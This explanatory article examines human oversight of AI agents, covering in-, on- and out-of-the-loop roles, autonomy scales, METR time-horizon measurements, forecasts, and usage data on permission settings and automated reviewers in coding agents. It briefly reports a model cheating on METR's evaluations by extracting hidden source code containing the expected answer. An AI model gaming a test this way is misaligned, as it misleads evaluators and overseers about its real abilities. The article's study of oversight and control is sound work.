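# Human oversight of AI agents: people in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

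## What do in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop mean?

Human oversight of AI agents means having people approve, watch, stop or review the actions of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Three phrases describe a person's role. A person is *in the loop* when an action does not happen until they approve it. A person is *on the loop* when they are watching and the action happens unless they stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the action while the process runs, so they can only set the process up beforehand or review it afterwards.

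Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles drew most of these distinctions in the 1970s, and people debating autonomous weapons put the three labels together in the 2010s. Companies now apply them to software that writes code, answers customers and moves money. The labels have also gained other meanings, so two people who both want "a human in the loop" can have quite different arrangements in mind.

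### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools that change things in the world. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines agents a little more broadly, as any compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. These actions include fetching information from a website and clicking a button on a user's behalf. Tools are the software an agent uses to take such actions.

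Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own produces only text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives the values the tool needs, such as "send payment" with an account number and an amount. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next call, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops the run.

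The request and its execution are therefore separate events, and oversight can happen between them. The program can hold the call until a person answers, run it after a delay, or run it at once. An intervention point is any place in a process where a person can inspect, change or stop what the system does. An approval gate is an intervention point where the agent waits for a person's permission.

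Whether an agent needs human approval before acting need not depend on how capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run continuously without supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools may have to consult its user before each action.

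A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens the invoices that arrive by email, compares each one with the purchase order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details, instructs the bank to pay and enters the payment in the accounts. An invoice for €18,000 then arrives from a packaging supplier. Everything on it matches except the bank account, which is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have got into its email.

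### Three tests

A person's role in an action, here the sending of the €18,000, depends on whether they must act for it to proceed, whether they can stop it, and when they learn of it.

Suppose the agent prepares the payment and then waits at an approval gate. A clerk in the accounts department sees the supplier, the amount and the account number, and the payment goes through only if the clerk approves it. The clerk is in the loop, so the payment is delayed if the clerk is away.

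With the clerk on the loop, the agent puts the same payment in a queue that the clerk can see, and the payment goes to the bank after two hours unless the clerk cancels it. The clerk does not have to approve it, so it goes through even if the clerk is away the whole time.

With the clerk out of the loop, the agent sends the payment overnight, and the clerk finds it at the end of the month when checking the accounts against the bank statement. The company can still phone the bank and try to recover the money, but it is too late to stop the payment.

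| Role | Must a person act for the action to proceed? | Can a person stop it? | When does the person learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Before it happens |
| On the loop | No | Yes, while the chance to step in lasts | Before or while it happens |
| Out of the loop | No | No | Afterwards, if at all |

The first test is what happens when the person does nothing. If the clerk is absent, the payment will be late if they are in the loop, but the company may lose €18,000 if they are on the loop. The third test exposes weak arrangements. A cancel button helps only someone who knows about the payment while the button still works. If the queue held payments for three seconds, or if nobody had the screen open, the clerk would in practice be out of the loop, even if their job description put them on it.

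### Where the terms come from

The loop was originally a control loop. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Someone steering a boat by hand does the measuring, comparing and correcting themselves. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied what happens when a computer takes over that work and the person supervises it, which engineers call supervisory control. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes Sheridan's definition, in which the person intermittently gives the computer subgoals and receives information back, while the computer runs a continuous inner loop of sensing and acting.

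Sheridan split the supervisor's work into five steps: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Only monitoring and intervening have to happen while the process runs. A company that lets its payment agent work overnight with nobody watching has given up those two steps but still does the other three, so a process can involve a good deal of human work even when everyone is out of the loop.

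The best-known scale of human and machine control comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the work unaided. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that the scale's levels were a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. The table below paraphrases the ten levels, as listed by Tsamados and colleagues, and matches them to the three roles.

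| Level | Who does what | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement | In the loop |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | In the loop |
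| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did | Out of the loop |
| 8 | The same, but it tells the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The same, but the computer determines what to tell the person | Out of the loop |
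| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Out of the loop |

The old scale and the loop terms match only loosely at the low end, where the person does much more than approve. At the high end, the scale makes finer distinctions than the loop terms do. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. For the supplier company, the chance of finding a fraud depends heavily on whether someone gets a full list of payments every morning, has to ask for a log, or gets a summary containing only what the agent selected.

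Level 6, the only level that matches "on the loop", changed as later writers condensed the table. In the 1978 version, the computer informed the person in plenty of time. In the shorter version that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, it allows "a restricted time to veto", which is a weaker guarantee. They also point out that Level 6 assumes the person can issue a stop command, but the model has functions only for requesting, selecting, approving, starting and reporting an action, not for stopping one.

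Sheridan later said he was surprised that people had taken the levels so seriously. Tsamados and colleagues add that there is no proper guidance on how to apply the levels in different settings, and that they have become less relevant even to the people who devised them. One problem with a single scale is that a machine may do some parts of a job and not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

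In the supplier company, reading the invoices and bank records is acquisition. Matching them and flagging oddities is analysis. Choosing whether to pay is the decision, and instructing the bank is implementation. A clerk at an approval gate is in the loop because the clerk makes the decision, but how much the clerk knows depends on the agent's acquisition and analysis. If the approval screen shows "invoice matches purchase order" and leaves out the new bank account, the clerk decides without knowing the most important fact. Johnson and colleagues raise the same problem with the low levels of the 1978 scale. They doubt that a machine has the smaller role when it filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are.

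The three-way wording became prominent through the debate over weapons. American military planners were using "on the loop" for the supervisory control of drones by 2009. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaigning organisation published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the three categories and presented them as a division already in common use. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. (The US Defense Department had terms of its own, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched to the three.)

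Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively outside human control. For the same reason, the payment queue with a three-second hold does not count as having a person on the loop. A job title and a button are not enough unless the person has a real opportunity to intervene.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" usually means that people supply labels or feedback from which a model learns. This usage causes more confusion than the military one. People may label the examples that would teach the model most, or compare a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the model towards the ones people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The loop is the training process. Tsamados and colleagues class such feedback as an indirect form of human intervention,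 which is fair, since it changes what the system later does. But it does not delay any action for human approval. A clerk who corrects last month's misread invoices may make next month's payments more accurate, but today's €18,000 payment will still go out. A software vendor can truthfully advertise a human in the loop in this sense while selling an agent whose actions nobody approves.

### Five roles for the user

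The older schemes dealt with machines that did one kind of job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adapts the idea to current AI agents, sorting them into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The essay describes one research agent at each level, with the same model, tools and user request, to show that the same system can work at any of them.

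An operator stays in charge throughout and is in the loop for everything. The agent helps on request and may propose actions, but it carries them out only after the operator approves. In the supplier company, the clerk would work through the invoices, and the agent would fill in forms and look up records.

A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. The clerk might handle disputed invoices while the agent pays the routine ones, in which case the clerk is on the loop for the agent's share.

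A user who acts as a consultant has less control. The agent leads the planning and execution, and asks the user for preferences and advice. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control directly or edit its output. The user is still mostly on the loop, with a say over the plan at the start.

"Approver" is the role name most likely to mislead, because it suggests someone who approves each action. In this framework, an agent with an approver has the second-highest of five levels of autonomy. It contacts the user only when it cannot proceed alone, because it has hit a failure it cannot get past, needs a password, or has reached a consequential action that requires a signature. The user is in the loop for these cases, some of which they can specify in advance. For everything else, the user is on the loop if they are watching and able to step in, and out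 of the loop otherwise. "A person approves the agent's payments" could therefore describe a clerk who sees every payment or one who sees only four a month.

An observer can read the agent's activity logs but cannot give input or change its course. The only control is an emergency switch that shuts off all of the agent's activity. The observer is therefore out of the loop for any single payment, because they cannot refuse the €18,000 payment and let the rest go through. An observer who is following the logs and can reach the switch is on the loop for the process as a whole, but only crudely, because they can intervene only by stopping every payment.

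The five levels don't map neatly onto the three roles because the levels describe how much involvement an agent calls for over a whole task, while the roles describe what a person can do about one action. The essay's "user" can also be either a human or another AI agent, so a payment agent that answers to a second agent still has an approver in the essay's terms. By the definitions above, no person is in the loop in that case. The second agent is an automated reviewer, a model or program that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

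### Two common confusions

"Out of the loop" has a second meaning in research on human performance. It describes people who supervise automation but have lost track of what the system is doing, and so are slow to notice a problem or unable to deal with it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, uses "out-of-the-loop performance problems" in this sense. Someone whose role is on the loop can be out of the loop in this second sense. For example, a clerk who has watched a queue run without faults for six months may still have a working cancel button but no longer be paying attention to the queue. Below, "out of the loop" refers to the role.

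The three roles apply to individual actions, so asking which role a whole system has is another confusion. A similar problem arose with Sheridan and Verplank's table, which they titled as one for "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched it to cover all the activity of complex systems, and point out that nearly any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. The supplier company could sensibly use all three roles in one workflow. The agent could read and match invoices with nobody involved (out of the loop), put routine payments to known accounts in the two-hour queue (on the loop), and need a clerk's approval for any payment to a new account (in the loop).

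How finely a company divides the work into actions also matters. If the agent collects the day's 300 payments into a batch and asks the clerk for one approval, the clerk is in the loop for the batch, since no payment goes out without that approval. Whether the clerk is also in the loop for the €18,000 payment depends on the approval screen. If it lists each payment, marks the new account and lets the clerk strike out a single line, the clerk has a real decision to make about that payment. If it shows only a total and a button, the clerk can block the fraud only by refusing to pay the other 299 suppliers as well, and has no reason to do so.

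## How is the human role expected to change as agents improve?

Many people who build or study agents expect the human role to change in three stages. While an agent is new, people are in the loop and approve each action. Once it has proved reliable, they move on the loop, where they watch it work and step in when something looks wrong. Later they move out of the loop, where they only set goals and limits beforehand and audit the results, without following the run.

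The usual reason for the first move is higher reliability, but a high approval rate is a poor reason to remove a gate unless someone also knows what the refusals were worth. Suppose the clerk at the supplier company has approved 5,000 payments and refused three. At a minute each, the approvals took about 83 hours, and nearly all of them changed nothing except how long a supplier waited. A two-hour queue that the clerk only watches would probably take less of the clerk's time, but if each refusal stopped an €18,000 fraud, those 83 hours saved €54,000.

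The second move happens because tasks get longer and agents more numerous. Someone who checks on an agent at step 900 of an overnight task has to reconstruct the first 899 steps to judge the next one. The growing number of agents causes problems sooner than the longer tasks do. If each agent needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes a clerk 30 seconds, one clerk can serve four agents and do nothing else. A company with 40 agents then needs either ten clerks or agents that require fewer decisions.

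### What practitioners expect

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, banking, defence and aviation. A person in the loop was the default throughout. Many practitioners expected people to move on the loop, but few organisations had made that change. None of the practitioners described the next stage, in which people define the intent, the constraints and the rules for exceptions, and the AI works with limited supervision.

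A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry said that people should always be in the loop at the start, and that as confidence builds the industry can "incrementally release the human". The consultant also described engineers who moved too fast, giving a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle, the vehicle went off course and triggered its kill switch.

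Some organisations keep people in the loop because of policy or law, not because agents are unreliable. One bank's policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. A practitioner in defence surveillance said that national law, rather than technical ability, prevents people from moving to an on-the-loop role, and expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

The interviews covered only eighteen people, chosen for variety, so they cannot show how common a view is, and the participants' work mostly concerned software engineering. Still, the interviews changed the researchers' minds. Two of them had earlier published a ladder of five levels of AI adoption, but Bosch and colleagues now reject a single ladder and say that more autonomy is not inherently better. They hypothesise that risk arises when an agent's authority exceeds the testing, data controls, containment and human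 oversight around it. On that view, a better model does not by itself justify taking the human out of the loop, because the organisation's means of checking the model must improve too. Several practitioners reported instead that the burden of checking was growing faster than people's capacity to review. That could also push people out of the loop, even though the agent had not been shown to be reliable.

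Some programmers already work at the goal-setting stage for part of the day. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes writing a "loop specification" instead of prompting an agent at every step. The specification consists of a trigger, a goal, a check on the result, a stopping rule and a memory that lasts between runs. For the supplier company, the trigger might be the arrival of an invoice and the goal a correct payment by the due date. The check would compare the account number with the one on file, and the stopping rule would hand the case to the clerk if they differed.

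Macedo classified fifty published specifications by their main form of checking. Half used a deterministic pass-or-fail test, and another fifth used a fixed rule. In 22% a model judged the result, and only one relied mainly on a person. A public catalogue of examples is weaker evidence than usage data of how many programmers work this way, but it indicates which work suits the approach, such as software, which comes with tests. Macedo argues that a goal resting on pure judgement cannot be run like this, because the agent has no reproducible way to know when to stop. It is easy to test whether an account number matches the file, for example, but deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a new account is believable takes judgement.

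### How long a task can an agent finish?

The case for longer unsupervised runs draws heavily on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that an agent succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*. In a simple form the curve is

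p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and set *b* to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Its 80% horizon is 10 hours and its 99% horizon is about 24 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

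The 50% horizon has grown quickly. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year.

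The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. In a January revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on its older set of tasks, so the recent estimates all fall between about three and four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

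The doublings are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A company that replaces its clerk with an automatic test therefore risks having an agent pass the test without doing the work.

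METR says the horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can be left alone. It says agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, 300 invoices a day are 300 tasks of a few minutes each. The supplier company gains little when its agent's horizon grows from a day to a week, because the agent could already handle tasks that short. Whether the clerk can stop checking depends on how often the agent gets a short task wrong.

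The tasks in the original suite also have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models tested by the research group Epoch AI met its standard for its own employees on tasks from its own work. And when METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and an agent left to pursue a broad goal has to make that kind of choice.

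Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. This ratio calls for some caution, because the 26.7 hours is itself estimated from a different index of capability, and Naam acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some tasks may be impossible. Even a much smaller gap would be a problem for anyone using the chart to decide when to stop supervising agents.

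### Why success half the time is not enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer can run it five times and keep a version that passes the tests. Rerunning helps less than the average success rate suggests, though, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it could therefore never solve more than about two thirds of them.

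An agent gets only one run at each payment, and the company may not learn for weeks that a payment was wrong. Each run therefore has to be right the first time, which is hard when it has many steps. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole run succeeds is *r* to the power *n*, where *r* is the reliability of each step and *n* is the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
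|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will usually finish a ten-step job, fail most hundred-step jobs and almost never finish a thousand-step one. An agent that completes half its hundred-step jobs is already right on 99.3% of steps. To complete 99% of them, it would have to be right on 99.99% of steps, which means cutting its error rate per step by a factor of about 70. The factor is about the same for jobs of other lengths.

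Real agents can do better or worse than this simple model predicts. They can notice and repair mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes part of the growth in horizons to that ability. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and completes a hundred-step run 90% of the time instead of 37%. But a single false belief can spoil many steps. If the agent accepts the fraudster's bank account as the packaging supplier's new one, it will repeat the error on every later invoice from that supplier.

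When payments are separate, one wrong payment doesn't affect the next, so errors add up rather than compound. At 99.9% accuracy, 300 payments a day produce about one wrong payment every three days. That may be tolerable if the typical error is a duplicate payment to a known supplier, who will return it, and intolerable if it is €18,000 sent to a thief. Whether the clerk should move from approving payments to watching the agent therefore depends as much on the type of payment as on the agent's average accuracy.

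### A forecast of rapid change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster change than the practitioners do. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the group member who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029.

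Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their minds because of new evidence about the speed of AI progress, not because of task length. In August, they had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. The forecasters translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. The most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

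Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher, from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

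If the forecast is right, there would be about a year to release human control of AI research in stages. Human reviewers would understand the work less well than the agents doing it, and waiting for them at every step would lose most of the agents' speed. Approval would make sense at only a few points, such as the start of a large training run or the release of a model. The underwater consultant's method of building a test record before each release of control would be hard to follow when the next system arrives before the record for the last one is complete. Lifland and colleagues do not think anyone is ready for this. They say companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue what people intend, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of development.

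### Accounts that question the sequence

Both the gradual and the rapid version assume that better agents lead to less human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* disputes this because it treats autonomy as the developer's choice. It suggests that research keeps moving towards automation partly because benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. It proposes tests in which a user works with the agent, and certificates from an independent body that would tell other developers and agents how autonomously an agent behaves. If autonomy is a choice, equally capable agents should end up working at very different levels of autonomy, with some of the most capable still waiting for a person's approval. The staged account predicts that those differences will fade as reliability rises. It is easier to show that developers can limit an agent's autonomy than that they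 will, especially under competitive pressure.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the predicted direction of change but expect it to happen more slowly. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. When industrial machines took over manual labour, many people moved into operating and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will likewise consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. None of the other accounts predicts this growth in oversight work. On this view, people who write payment rules, investigate exceptions and test the agent would succeed the clerk who once approved payments.

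Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks in METR's November update and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with slow change, but it concerns one AI developer's own research, which has few customers, regulators or old systems to wait for. AI research could speed up sharply while most companies keep approving payments much as they do now. The accounts conflict over what happens next, as the AI Futures Project's forecast includes AI that can do all white-collar work, possibly before 2028, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take far longer to spread through ordinary workplaces.

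In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues reject the final stage. They argue that the risks to people grow as people cede more control to an agent. They recommend systems over which people keep some control, but do not predict what companies will do. Their argument implies that ceding more control adds risk even when the agent is good at its job, whereas the staged account treats proven reliability as enough reason to hand over control.

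One objection to relying on human judgement is that people make mistakes too. If a clerk wrongly approves one payment in 200 and an agent errs on one in 10,000, relying on the clerk instead of the agent would cost the company money. This argument is persuasive for routine payments, where the company can count both kinds of error. It is much less persuasive for an agent that can rewrite its own payment rules, because the error rate measured under the old rules no longer describes what the agent will do.

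## How fast is the human role changing in practice?

Programmers who use coding agents are moving quickly from in the loop to on the loop, and some let their agents run unsupervised. There is much less evidence about other kinds of work. Most of the measurements come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both companies gain when customers give the agents more freedom, but no outsider has usage records as detailed as theirs.

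A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, most new users of Claude Code began in the loop, because the default settings required them to approve each action. Usage data show how soon and in what ways they changed that arrangement.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that when its own staff used Claude Code, the tool completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

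*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a much larger study that Anthropic published in February 2026, covers all interactive use of Claude Code and measures the length of each turn. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

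The length of the longest turns then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users lowered it, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people back from holiday set smaller, more tightly defined tasks. The earlier near-doubling covers only one turn in a thousand over a single quarter, which is too little to extrapolate from. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

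Permission settings are a more direct measure. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. For example, a clerk who approves every supplier payment rarely has to cancel one, because the clerk refuses the bad ones beforehand. If the clerk moves to a queue that pays automatically after two hours, cancelling becomes the only way to stop a payment, so cancellations rise.

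Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They are evidence that many experienced users are still involved, but cancellations would rise in the clerk's queue even if the clerk paid no more attention than before. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

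The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before an action. A user can therefore be on the loop for most of a session and in the loop when the agent stops. How well that works depends on whether the agent stops at the right moments, which the study could not establish.

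### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models alone were responsible, turn length should have jumped with each release. Another is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

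The study also compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn length of about 42 minutes. The comparison adds little, because the time horizon measures task difficulty and Anthropic itself says the two figures are not directly comparable.

The smooth growth is good evidence that habits and product design matter as well as capability. It is harder to tell whether the unused autonomy is wasted. An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon, so a user who stops it early may be losing useful work or preventing a failure. The staff figures are the best evidence on this, since people intervened less and got better results, but the models and the product were also improving over the same months.

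If the overhang is real, users or the vendor can change the human role by changing a setting, without any new model.

### Who plans and who executes

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. The study distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

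On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around ten actions. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16 actions.

Making a decision is different from approving it. If Claude chose a command and then waited at a permission prompt, the study would count the decision as Claude's, even though the user was in the loop for the action. The 20% figure doesn't mean that people had given up control over the other 80%. It also doesn't show how fast the division of labour is changing, because it is an average over seven months.

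In the study, users who knew more about a task delegated more of it. The agent took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed an expert. Novice sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. So the users who delegated most were also best placed to judge the result.

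The kind of work also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, including deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in deployment or live systems can reach customers immediately. The study leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and no user is in the conversation. People are most likely to be out of the loop in this kind of use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

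### From permission prompts to automated reviewers

By June 2026, many users had removed some approval steps themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports settings data from that month showing that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. An allow-rule lets the agent run any matching command without asking.

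Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, lets the agent write and run any Python program. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

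The 25% from June and the figure of over 40% from February measure different things. The February figure is the share of experienced users' sessions that used full auto-approval, while the June figure covers all users and is based on how sessions began. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that users had become more cautious.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to offer an automated reviewer in place of a human one. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, as a research preview for Claude Code in March, and OpenAI followed in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's reviewer works in Codex. The agent acts freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

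In an illustration based on 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore faced three requests instead of the 720 they would have faced under manual approval. Across sessions in general, interruptions fell roughly 200-fold. By the end of April, this mode accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process).

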